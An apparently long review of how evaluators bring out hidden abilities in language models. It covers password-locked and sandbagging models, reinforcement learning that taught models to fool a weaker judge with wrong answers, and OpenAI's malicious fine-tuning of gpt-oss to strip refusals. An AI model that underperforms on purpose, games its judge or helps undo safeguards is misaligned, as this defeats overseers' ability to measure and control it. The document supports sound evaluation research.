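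Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether abilities locked from the start of training are harder to unlock than those locked later. They trained small models, with 18 million weights, to apply a series of simple functions to four numbers, and locked some models from the start and others by fine-tuning afterwards. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, but still only a small number. This makes it less likely that the main results depend entirely on shallow fine-tuning, though a toy task with 32 functions is very different from pretraining on the web.

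Another concern is that locking trains a model on thousands of strong answers as well as weak ones, so the good behaviour is recently learned and easy to bring back. An ordinary model may never have practised the skill in the form the test requires. Greenblatt and colleagues partly addressed this with a lock that had no password. They trained a model to solve problems well in English and badly in Spanish with a different notation for formulas. The model had never seen a good solution in the Spanish format, yet a few were enough to unlock it. However, it had practised the same mathematics in English. The team expects that abilities which ordinary training happens to leave hidden may take many more examples to recover.

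Le and colleagues compared models locked by fine-tuning with models that underperformed because of their prompt. The directions that separated good from bad behaviour in the two kinds of model were almost at right angles, and a direction from the prompted models recovered nothing in the fine-tuned ones. So a method that works on one kind of artificial lock may fail on another, and it might also fail on whatever hides an ability in an ordinary model.

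### When nobody can write the demonstrations

Good demonstrations are easy to get for school-level science and much harder for original research. There are none for tasks that only the model being tested can do. Taylor and colleagues warn that even when good demonstrations exist, training a reasoning model on someone else's solutions could disrupt its own way of reasoning and lower its score.

Researchers study this problem by using a weak model to train a stronger one. Sometimes the stronger model ends up better than its teacher, as the locked models did when they learned from Llama 7B. Researchers call this result *weak-to-strong generalization*. The practical aim, according to *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), is for people to act as the weak supervisors of models more capable than they are.

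*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* applied the idea to models trained to underperform in mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming. Supervised fine-tuning on a weaker model's demonstrations, followed by reinforcement learning with the weaker model as judge, recovered 88% to 99% of full performance, according to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models*. Supervised fine-tuning alone fell short when the demonstrating model was much weaker, and reinforcement learning alone mostly taught the models to write wrong answers that fooled the judge. Reinforcement learning on ten problems with verified answers also failed, because the models never tried the right approach.

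The combination probably works for the same reason as in the earlier experiments, where middling demonstrations gave reinforcement learning some successes to build on. But according to the abstract published by MATS, a research fellowship programme, it works only if the model can't tell training from normal use. The researchers also had correct answers to measure the recovery against. A developer whose model exceeds every available expert would have no such answers, so they couldn't tell whether training had recovered 99% of the ability or 50%.

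## Does the base model show more of the ability than the released model?

Testers fine-tune a released model to undo whatever may be hiding an ability. If they have access to the base model, they could instead test the model as it was before post-training hid anything. This helps only if the base model can show the ability in a form a test can measure, which varies greatly between abilities.

### The chess program that always loses

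AI safety researchers have debated online whether developers should test base models, as well as post-trained ones, for dangerous abilities. Those in favour argue that post-training can teach a model to stop showing an ability it still has. One researcher illustrated this with an imaginary chess program whose trainers reward it for making them work hard to win but punish it whenever it beats them. The finished program loses every game, but it has to judge positions well to lose narrowly, and the training may even have made it better at this.

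If post-training only hides an ability, the base model may still show it. But if post-training also improves the ability, a test of the base model will underestimate how capable the released model is. The researcher who proposed such tests had no remedy for this.

Critics replied that developers mostly train models to show their abilities, because they want models that write good software and complete long tasks. For tasks such as hacking or building weapons, post-training may well hide abilities, but the critics expected a little fine-tuning to bring them back. They also argued that base models do badly on long, open-ended tasks even with careful prompting, so a base model's failures would reveal little. They recommended testing a helpful-only model instead.

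The two sides disagreed less than this suggests. The researcher who proposed testing base models agreed that a helpful-only model would score higher, possibly much higher, and did not intend the chess program to describe current training. However, as with the locked Llama models, an ability can stay hidden even after training has removed a model's refusals.

### Knowledge, mathematics and instructions

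On tests of knowledge, base models do about as well as post-trained ones. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores for about 7,000 models on six benchmarks. They estimated the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed for each amount of computing power used in pretraining. Base models were already close to that score on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. They were far below it on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark and on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow instructions such as a word limit.

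This comparison uses the best post-trained models rather than each base model's own released version, so the gaps show what post-training can achieve, not its usual effect. The low IFEval scores are also unsurprising, since base models have had little or no training to follow instructions.

Base models' scores are also an unreliable guide to how well they can score after post-training. Zhang and colleagues found that base models with more pretraining often scored lower than ones with less, while the top post-trained scores rose much more steadily with computing power. Part of this difference is expected, because a top score estimated from many models varies less than a single model's score. In mathematics, the top scores for a given amount of computing power also kept rising as training methods improved.

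Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, better predicted how models would perform after post-training by asking base models to judge answers instead of writing them. They created about 28,700 pairs of answers to medical, legal, creative and other tasks. One answer in each pair met every criterion on a list, and the other failed one to five. The base models' accuracy at picking the better answer correlated at about 0.9 with the scores of their post-trained versions. Scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests only weakly predicted how well models would give medical advice.

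The test also correctly predicted that a Qwen base model with 4 billion weights would overtake an older one with 7 billion after reinforcement learning. A base model can apparently recognise a good answer before it can reliably write one. But a correlation only helps to rank models and does not predict how well any of them will do. The models ranged from 4 billion to 1 trillion weights, so part of the correlation may reflect that stronger models are better at both tasks.

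### Agent tasks

In an early comparison of agents, post-trained GPT-4 did much better than its base model. METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gave versions of GPT-4 the same simple program for running commands on a computer. On 195 tasks, such as repairing a server or building a small website, the base model succeeded 5% of the time and the version released in June 2023 succeeded 30% of the time. This gap was about as large as the one between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. However, METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, and expected that more effort would narrow the gap.

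*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a method designed for base models, which presents the task as a log for the model to continue. The log begins with the first three steps of another model's attempt, which may show the files in a project but not the solution. The base model then writes a thought and a command, and a program runs the command and adds the result to the log. This repeats for up to 30 steps. If the model repeats itself or submits its work without changing anything, it gets a single hint.

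The format of the log greatly affects how much of the ability a base model shows. On a sample of 100 tasks, a Qwen base model succeeded 4% of the time when the log was in JSON, a strict data format, and 33% of the time when the log combined ordinary headings with tags around the commands. Testing only with JSON would have missed most of the ability.

Even with the better format, base models did worse than their post-trained versions. The table shows results for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems in software projects:

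| | Qwen3.5-35B, base | Qwen3.5-35B, post-trained | MiMo-V2.5, base | MiMo-V2.5, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the problem | 34% | 49% | 38% | 74% |
| Ran tests | 86% | 97% | 77% | 99.8% |
| Revised the code after a failed test | 32% | 64% | 28% | 57% |
| Explicitly submitted a solution | 21% | 52% | 27% | 89% |

The base models could already do each part of the work, but they were much less likely to recover from a mistake or finish the job. With eight attempts per problem, the MiMo base model solved 59% of the problems, fewer than the post-trained version solved in one attempt. The comparison is not fully controlled, because the post-trained models used a standard agent program and didn't get the three opening steps.

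Base models have also changed, because pretraining can now include records of agents at work. Qin and colleagues tested their own model at several stages of pretraining. Its success rate rose from 10% to 27% during the stage when they first added such records and also trained on longer texts. Either change could have caused the improvement. Tests of a base model trained on these records don't show what it could do before it was trained to act as an agent.

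### Calibration

Post-training can also make a model less well calibrated. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it assigns a probability of 80% are right. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that post-training can damage calibration even as it improves accuracy.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured this in six pairs of base and post-trained models. They sorted the probabilities that each model gave to multiple-choice options into ten groups and calculated the expected calibration error (ECE):

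ECE = sum over groups of (share of all options in the group) × |share that were correct − average probability|

On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, but it also raised the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, by 13.1 points. Using the chat format added another 2.7 points to the ECE. In the smaller Qwen3 model, the total ECE rose from 4% to 24%.

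The reweighting formula from earlier shows how accuracy and overconfidence can rise together. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40% on a group of questions, so A is right for 60% of them. If the model can't separate those questions from the rest, the average reward is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A by e², or about 7.4, which raises its probability to 92%. A sampled answer is now right 58% of the time instead of 52%, but the model is overconfident in A, which is still right for only 60% of the questions.

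Pretraining has the opposite effect, because its loss is lowest when probabilities match how often answers are right. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue that this is why base models are also well calibrated when they write answers in their own words. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Post-trained models were not reliably calibrated, nor were base models that reasoned step by step. Nakkiran and colleagues propose that a model can adjust its confidence in pretraining only if it can predict its likely answer before it starts writing. The base model may therefore have no advantage on problems that need long reasoning.

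Some of the calibration lost in post-training is easy to recover. In the experiments by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, post-trained models were on average 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. Asking the models to rate their own answers as if a user had written them improved calibration without further training. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can also produce models that are both accurate and well calibrated if the training signal accounts for uncertainty as well as reward.

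A base model can be well calibrated without being good at estimating whether the released model's answers are right. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) used base models to estimate the probability that answers from five Qwen3 reasoning models were right. This worked worse than checking how often a reasoning model gave the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly.

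### Variety

Released models also give less varied answers than base models. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers per prompt from versions of Olmo 3 7B and measured how much they differed in meaning. Across 15 tasks, the final reasoning model kept 38% of the base model's variety and the final chat model kept 34%. A version trained with reinforcement learning but without SFT or DPO kept 93%. The reasoning model lost most of its variety during SFT, perhaps because the examples used there came from only two teacher models.

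Some of the lost variety came from mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues compared just the correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on one programming benchmark and 83% on IFEval. The post-trained models' stories were much more alike than the base model's, but an AI judge preferred the post-trained models' stories in over 97% of comparisons.

Similar losses appear in other model families. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) found that the Llama 3 8B base model's answers were about three times as varied as the post-trained version's, but scored only about a sixth as high for quality. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), larger post-trained models generally wrote less varied stories than smaller ones. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) grouped ten answers to each question by the word pairs they shared. The Qwen3-14B base model's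 answers fell into 9.3 groups on average, and the post-trained version's into 3.6. This method probably exaggerates the base model's variety, because two answers can mean the same thing but share few words.

This variety helps a tester mainly when the model gets many attempts at each problem, as in the comparisons where base models overtook models trained by reinforcement learning.

### Recognising authors and continuing chess games

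Some abilities may show up mainly when a model continues a text instead of answering a question. Users of the GPT-4 base model have reported that it could identify a text's author. While helping the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler with some writing, it repeatedly named Drexler as the author. In another case, it continued a programmer's draft blog post and, after about two rounds, produced a link to her drafts that included her name. The released GPT-4, by contrast, often declined to answer questions it treated as too speculative.

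These are anecdotes, and nobody seems to have counted the wrong guesses. But they fit Laubrock's finding that post-training made models worse on average at judging whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. A helpful-only model might not show this ability either, if training has taught it to avoid bold guesses.

Chess could be another example. Most games in the pretraining data are probably lists of moves in standard notation, so a model may play better when continuing such a list than when asked for a move in conversation. This is an argument from participants in the debate, not a measured result, but the large effect of the log format on agents makes it plausible. The advantage might come more from the format than from the base model, since a tester could also ask a released model to continue a list of moves.

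### Losses hidden by average scores

A model that forgets one fact and learns another has the same average score as before, so Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared answers question by question in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They studied nearly 30 pairs of models, each pair from before and after a stage of training, on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. They measured forgetting as the share of questions that went from right to wrong, and gains as the share that went from wrong to right.

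Lucky guesses can inflate this measure of forgetting. Suppose a model gets 70% of four-option questions right and guesses whenever it doesn't know. It then knows the answers to 60% and gets another 10% right by luck. To estimate how many of those lucky answers will later turn wrong, Harmon and colleagues multiply the 10% by the later model's overall error rate. If that rate is still 30%, they subtract 3 percentage points from the measured forgetting.

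This correction is probably too small, because a model will mostly have to guess again on the same questions. If its knowledge did not change, it would get three-quarters of its lucky guesses wrong the second time, or 7.5% of all questions. After the correction, 4.5% would still count as forgotten. The study may therefore overstate both losses and gains.

Even so, the measured losses were mostly low to moderate. Instruction training caused the largest losses on tests of culture and general knowledge, though the culture tests contained only questions about sports and film recommendations. The models gained substantially in mathematics. Training base models to reason produced similar losses and larger gains, especially in mathematics and logic. Larger models generally forgot less.

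Some of this apparent forgetting was a failure to answer in the required form. Several models trained on code gave a number instead of an option's letter, or put their answer inside a program. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish lost knowledge from knowledge that the prompt failed to bring out. They also attribute many of the gains to better elicitation, since instruction-trained models can use their knowledge without carefully designed prompts.

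In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) looked for losses that knowledge tests miss. They trained seven instruction-trained models further on legal or medical material, so their results are about later adaptation, not the step from base to released model. After training on legal data, a Qwen model with 80 billion weights did slightly better on MMLU-Pro and IFEval, but its score for handling different languages fell by 16.4%. SFT caused the largest losses overall. DPO caused smaller ones and partly reversed the damage when it came after SFT.

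### An ability that came and went

Comparing only the first and last versions of a model can miss an ability it had in between. Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026), in *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tracked models that match pictures with text. In one run, they trained a model to match pictures of birds with their species names, and also tested whether it could match pictures with descriptions of a bird's features that left out the name.

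For species not in the training data, accuracy on these descriptions rose from about 14% to a peak of roughly 16% to 18%. Training continued until the model was best at matching names, and by then almost all of this gain was gone. A tester with only the pretrained and final versions would have concluded that training never improved the ability.

The gain was small, and the result may not carry over to models that write text. In a case that Onda and colleagues examined more closely, the network still separated the pictures by species quite well after the ability had declined, but it matched them less reliably with the right descriptions. The network had apparently kept the visual information, although the test no longer showed it.

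### Which version is the better guide?

For mathematics, instruction following and long tasks with tools, testers should use a post-trained model. If the released model might refuse the task, as with hacking, a helpful-only version is better than the base model. A base model's low score on any of these tasks is weak evidence that it lacks the ability, since the format may have been unsuitable or the model may not have finished.

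The base and released models usually give similar results on factual knowledge, so testing the base model with a few worked examples is a useful check on whether post-training has hidden particular facts. The base model is the better guide to calibration on short answers and to the range of answers a model can give. It may also be the better guide to abilities that appear when a model continues a text, such as recognising authors, but there is little evidence for this. Testers need versions saved at different points in training to find an ability that peaks partway through.

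## How far can others raise a model's abilities after its release?

A helpful-only model shows what a released model could do if it stopped refusing. This is often close to the worst case for a model that stays on its developer's servers, because the developer can watch for misuse, add filters and withdraw the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough hardware can train the model further, so the version that matters most for safety may be one that someone trains later.

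### What changes when the weights are public

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a company can publish a closed model's weights later, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. It also can't see what they do with the model or make them install a corrected version. Users can switch off any filter that runs alongside the model. If one skilled group removes the model's refusals and shares the result, many people who couldn't have done the work themselves can use it.

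Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data are harmless and nobody intends it. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and retraining such models takes a lot of computing power and expertise.

Developers have often judged the risk of an open-weight release by how often the model refuses unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that this measures only the released version, whose refusals are the first thing an attacker would remove. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) describes an attacker who has the weights and chooses the training data, the method and the number of training steps. This attacker wants a model that complies with harmful requests and is still generally capable, so a worst-case test has to measure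 capability as well as compliance.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model with 117 billion weights, along with a smaller version. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI had first trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They call this malicious fine-tuning. They left out AI self-improvement, the third risk that OpenAI tracks under its safety framework, because the model was far below the framework's threshold for that risk and they thought a little more training was unlikely to change that.

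They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars. They assumed that this attacker could not build a similar model from scratch. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the model took 2.1 million GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $4.2 million, which is of the same order as the attacker's budget. Such an attacker would mainly lack the data, the know-how and the money for failed attempts.

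In the first stage, the team continued reinforcement learning with a reward for complying with unsafe requests, which brought the refusal rate close to zero. With some adjustment of the settings, the model kept its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

In the second stage, the team trained the model for one domain at a time. For biology, they combined reinforcement learning on specialist questions with practice at web browsing. They also added material on finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, where the model was furthest behind experts. For cybersecurity, the model practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, competition puzzles in which the player breaks into a program or system to find hidden text. The team blocked websites that contained solutions.

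To assess how dangerous the retrained model was in absolute terms, the researchers compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" capability level. In biology, a High model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers used a helpful-only o3 for biology and the ordinary o3 for cybersecurity, where it rarely refused. To see how much the retrained model added to what people could already download, they compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

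### Biology: strong answers, weak troubleshooting

The retrained model did well at answering written questions and less well at working out why an experiment had failed. The table shows its results on OpenAI's four internal biology tests, as reported by Wallace and colleagues and in the model card.

| Test | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | about 20% | above | below |
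| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print (multiple choice) | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' most common answers | between the two | 1 point above |
| Mistakes in published protocols | 42% for the median expert | below | below |
| Mistakes in unpublished protocols | 36.4% for a strong individual | below | below |

On the first test, the released model scored 0 because it refused to answer. On the second, the one-point lead over o3 could easily be noise, and it comes from a near-final version of gpt-oss. In the model card, which covers the release version, o3 leads on this test too.

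SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, also tested the retrained gpt-oss on four sets of questions. On average, it did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. OpenAI reports that the model was less reliable than o3 and gave answers with less depth in SecureBio's wider assessment, which included longer design tasks and manual testing.

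On the multiple-choice test of practical knowledge, taking the most common of many answers did not improve the model's score. Voting helps when the right answer is already the most likely one but single attempts often miss it. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. Voting helped a good deal in Gan and Isola's experiments with number puzzles. It probably failed here because the model, when wrong, gave the same wrong answer fairly consistently.

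### Cybersecurity: hardly any gain

The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. On professional-level challenges, which the team had kept out of the training data, the score rose by less than the margin of error. The final score was 3 points below o3's.

This score is pass@12, based on 16 attempts at each challenge. A challenge that the model solves only once in those 16 attempts still earns 75% of a full mark. Because rare successes already earn so much credit, training that only made them more frequent might barely change the score.

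OpenAI also tested the models in five simulated computer networks, where they had to chain several steps together. No model completed any of these exercises without help. The paper reports some success when the models were given hints, but the model card reports none. Zero successes in OpenAI's 30 trials is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 9.5%, at 95% confidence.

The team tried several other methods, including supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful attempts and letting the model choose the best of several possible next steps. None added more than four points. To estimate what persistence alone could achieve, Wallace and colleagues fitted the curve

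pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the chance of success in one attempt and α allows for attempts that resemble one another. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If α is 0.5, 100 attempts help only as much as 10 independent ones. According to the fitted curve, the model would need about 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching published code for weaknesses on their own computer. On a live system, hundreds of failures would be likely to attract attention.

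### How much of the gain was new skill?

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to web browsing. The released model refused often on only one of the four internal biology tests, the one with long written answers. Removing refusals probably explains most of the rise from zero on that test. OpenAI notes that every version of gpt-oss without refusals could handle all the topics that test covered, as could the rival open models once jailbreak prompts got past their refusals. On the other three tests, removing refusals can explain little of any gain.

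This part of the gain is a clear case of undoing suppression. Browsing is different because it lets a model use facts that its weights may not contain. Searching well is a general skill, and gpt-oss already had some of it before the retraining. Only the gain that remains after subtracting both parts could be new biological ability. The most natural place to look for it is protocol troubleshooting, where the model stayed below the experts even though the team had added training material for that weakness.

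The cybersecurity results work as a rough control because both of the main sources of improvement in biology were missing. The released model never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so retraining had no suppression to undo. Browsing didn't help either, since the retrained model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases and found something useful in only 4%. The retrained model did barely better on these tasks than the released one.

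That doesn't show that such training can't create new ability. OpenAI had already put gpt-oss through extensive reinforcement learning, which may have used up the easy gains, and the experiment had only 264 practice challenges. In the experiments on combining skills, whether reinforcement learning added anything often depended on the choice of training problems.

### Does the conclusion hold?

OpenAI concluded that the retrained model was below the High level in both domains and that releasing it would add little to what open models could already do. These conclusions rest on different comparisons, and the second is better supported.

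The other open models in the comparison were not retrained as gpt-oss was, and most of their results were without browsing. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore underestimate what a malicious user could do with those models. The underestimate makes gpt-oss look further ahead of them than it was, so correcting it would strengthen the claim that the release added little to what such a user could already do. It would also mean that the open models already available were more dangerous than their scores suggest.

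The one exception was the test on unpublished protocols, where both the released and the retrained gpt-oss did significantly better than the competing open models. The experts wrote these questions for the study from procedures that are not online, so no model could have memorised them. This makes the result stronger evidence than a lead on a public benchmark, although the test has only 52 protocols.

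A bigger problem with asking what each release adds is that small gains accumulate. If each of ten models scores 3 points higher than the one before, no single release looks important, but the last scores 27 points higher than the first. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem and recommend looking at absolute risk as well. The baseline rose during their own study. They first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, but the release of Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking then made gpt-oss's contribution look smaller.

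The claim about absolute risk depends heavily on the comparison with o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, and gpt-oss mostly did worse than o3. But the two scored about the same on SecureBio's question sets, and by then OpenAI was treating a newer system, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so the margin of safety may have been fairly narrow. Most of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for the skills that matter, and scores on them can overstate or understate the potential for real misuse.

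The ceiling that OpenAI measured also depended on its own methods. These were probably better than most attackers could manage in 2025, since the company used the same reinforcement learning system as for its own reasoning models. But the training sets were small and the tools simple. The team also did no further pretraining, so it didn't measure how much an attacker could gain by training the model on the hazardous texts that OpenAI had filtered out. It had only indirect evidence on this. OpenAI's o4-mini, whose pretraining included about twice as much biology, did no better than gpt-oss in biology once both models had stopped refusing requests.

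Outside reviewers from METR and SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang examined the method before release. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they marked as most urgent. In response, it added training data on protocols and the test with unpublished protocols. The reviewers also suggested applying best-of-several sampling to every test, but OpenAI did not do so because it expected little further gain. The review improved the study, but the reviewers only read a draft and some unpublished details and attended a one-hour question session, and did not retrain the model themselves.

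### Old weights, new methods

A worst-case test estimates the most that someone can get out of a model at the time of the test. That maximum may rise for years after release, even though the weights stay the same, because training methods, agent programs and the supply of good demonstrations change.

Wallace and colleagues found that most of the model's failures in cybersecurity had little to do with security. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, ignored hints or gave up on promising approaches. There may be room for improvement here, because better agent programs can help with such problems, for example by tracking progress and dividing up the work. Small gains in reliability can greatly raise the success rate on long tasks. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time finishes the whole task in 12% of attempts. At 97% per step, it finishes in 54%.

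Results from other areas point the same way. Zhang, Jin and colleagues found that top mathematics scores kept rising as post-training methods improved, and Qin and colleagues got much better results from a base model just by changing the format of the log. Newer models can also write demonstrations for older ones, and in the experiments on reasoning, imitating a stronger model was one of the more dependable ways of adding ability. These results don't show how much gpt-oss in particular could improve, and nobody can calculate in advance what limit its size sets on a skill like troubleshooting an experiment.

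An attacker will usually prefer to use newer weights than to train old ones more cleverly. When Amazon (2026) announced its open-weight model Ergo in December, it compared Ergo with other models on a private set of software tasks. Ergo solved 65%, Kimi K3.1 Pro, another current open-weight model, solved 59%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a closed model of the previous generation, solved 55%. On a public benchmark of scientific work at the command line, Kimi scored 36% and GPT-5.5 scored 6%. Both tests measure the general competence at long tasks that gpt-oss lacked in its security tests, though neither measures dangerous skills.

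How far others can raise an old model's abilities matters more if newer releases are better protected or harder to run. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single GPU with 80 GB of memory, which will keep it attractive to people with modest hardware. But protecting a model is difficult. Developers designed some defences against malicious fine-tuning for commercial services in which the provider controls later training, and a developer who publishes the weights gives up that control. *A Few Steps Further* examines why such defences weaken as training continues. Surviving a short test may therefore be weak evidence that a defence would withstand an attacker who is willing to train for longer.

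### Testing before release in 2026

OpenAI's argument for worst-case testing is stronger for the more capable open-weight models of 2026. One of the largest, Muse Spark Open, has 816 billion weights. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that Meta gave the model additional safety training because of the particular risks of open weights. Meta reports that it found strong safeguards in the categories it measured and that the model met the release thresholds in its safety framework. It refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report.

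Meta's announcement doesn't mention any attempt to undo the safety training or to train the model for a dangerous domain, though Meta may have done either and described it elsewhere. Extra safety training mostly affects the model as released, and in OpenAI's test the first stage of retraining removed nearly all refusals. To judge what "met the thresholds" means for an open-weight model, readers therefore need to know which version Meta tested and how hard the testers tried to make it more dangerous.

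Meta also advertises that the model runs on two desktop computers. That weakens the argument that the best open models are too large for most people to run. Retraining a model of that size still takes far more equipment than running it, but only one group has to do it before others can download the result.

One company's announcement can't show how common worst-case fine-tuning was among the other large releases of 2026, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM 5.3 and Mistral Large 4, or whether government institutes ran such tests themselves. No agreed standard seems to require them. Tse and colleagues, whose framework comes from the research organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, wrote in November 2026 that nobody had yet set out risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models. They argue that developers should act on warning signs at lower capability levels for open-weight models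 than for closed ones, because developers can't add safeguards to open-weight models after release.

Once the weights are public, outsiders can run their own worst-case tests without asking the developer for access. They may well find better methods than the developer did, but their results can affect only the next release because people have already downloaded the weights.

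## What can be concluded when only a fine-tuned version can be tested?

Outsiders can retrain an open-weight model, but with a closed model, most of them can only prompt a version that has already gone through post-training. A good score from that version is fairly easy to interpret, but a poor one could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that something in its training or in the test kept it from showing the ability.

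### Why failures are less informative than successes

If a model solves a hard problem that it can't have seen before, it has the ability to do so, whatever its training history, but a failure shows only that these prompts, tools and attempts weren't enough. The score is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability.

How much a failure should change a tester's mind depends on how often the test would have found the ability if it were there. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain ability. The tester then tries a method that brings out hidden abilities 90% of the time and never gives a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, the probability that the model has the ability falls to

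(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 9%

With a method that works only 30% of the time, it falls to just 41%.

Estimates of how often tests detect a hidden ability come mainly from experiments with password-locked models. The results range from full recovery of the ability after a single demonstration to very little recovery with any method. A tester who doesn't know what might be hiding an ability can't tell which result better predicts what their own tests would find.

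Successes need checking too, because the model may have guessed or memorised the answer in pretraining, and in some products a different model may have done the work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes outside evaluators testing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long agent tasks. The model refused about 35% of the tasks, and its safeguards handed work to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, partway through. The switch appeared in a separate log but not in the answer, so anyone who looked only at the answers could have credited Fable 5 with another model's work.

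### Explanations for a low score

Refusal is the easiest explanation to spot when the model openly declines, but harder to spot when it gives a vague or half-hearted answer. To account for refusals, the evaluators of Fable 5 reported separate results for tasks that it completed without an older model's help. These tasks may be easier or harder than the refused ones, so the separate score is not necessarily what Fable 5 would have achieved without safeguards.

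A cleaner check is to test the same weights with different safeguards. Anthropic released the next version under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1, with fewer safeguards, for approved users. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The cause was Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, although the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

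A helpful-only version also lacks most of the refusals that come from training. When Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run a covert influence campaign, the fully trained model refused, but it could have had the skill and still refused. The helpful-only version attempted the task and performed well below the level needed to run such a campaign on its own, which is much better evidence that the model lacked the skill.

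To check for formatting problems, testers can read a sample of the failed answers and repeat the test with a different layout. Changing the layout can make a large difference, as it did when a base model attempted software tasks. Sometimes the test software is at fault. OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's published scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, because it had set up the evaluation incorrectly.

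If the model had too few attempts, sampling more answers, preferably at more than one temperature, will show this. If it lacked tools or time, it needs another test with better tools or more time. Fine-tuning can't replace that test. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that fine-tuning doesn't show how much a model would gain from tools or from a program that helps it work as an agent.

Anthropic's biology tests on Mythos 5.1 show how much working conditions can affect a model's results. The model received measurements for a set of RNA sequences, and had to predict the values of other sequences and design new ones with high values. It had two hours of tool use. In a second version, it had 24 hours, twice as many tokens, and eight graded reports of earlier attempts by another Claude model. Anthropic found that the model's scores improved on every measure. The first result was therefore not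 the best the model could achieve, though some of the method used in the second version may have come from the reports.

Tools can also interfere with a test. In an exercise with the later Claude Mythos 5.2, teams of scientists ran into serious operational problems. A passage from Anthropic's system card, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), attributes these to particular products and tools, and not necessarily to the model. A tester who recorded only the final result could not have told whether the tools or the model caused the problems.

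Suppression is harder to check for. The usual method is to fine-tune the model briefly and see whether the ability returns faster than the training could have taught it. Che and colleagues found that this can be informative even about closed models that users can't fine-tune. In their experiments with unlearned models, fine-tuning generally recovered more than the best prompts did, and the two methods tended to succeed on the same models. They suggest using fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what future prompts might recover, and compare this with designing a building for several times its expected load.

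The estimate isn't always cautious, however: in two of the locked Mistral models, a prompt with worked examples recovered more than fine-tuning did.

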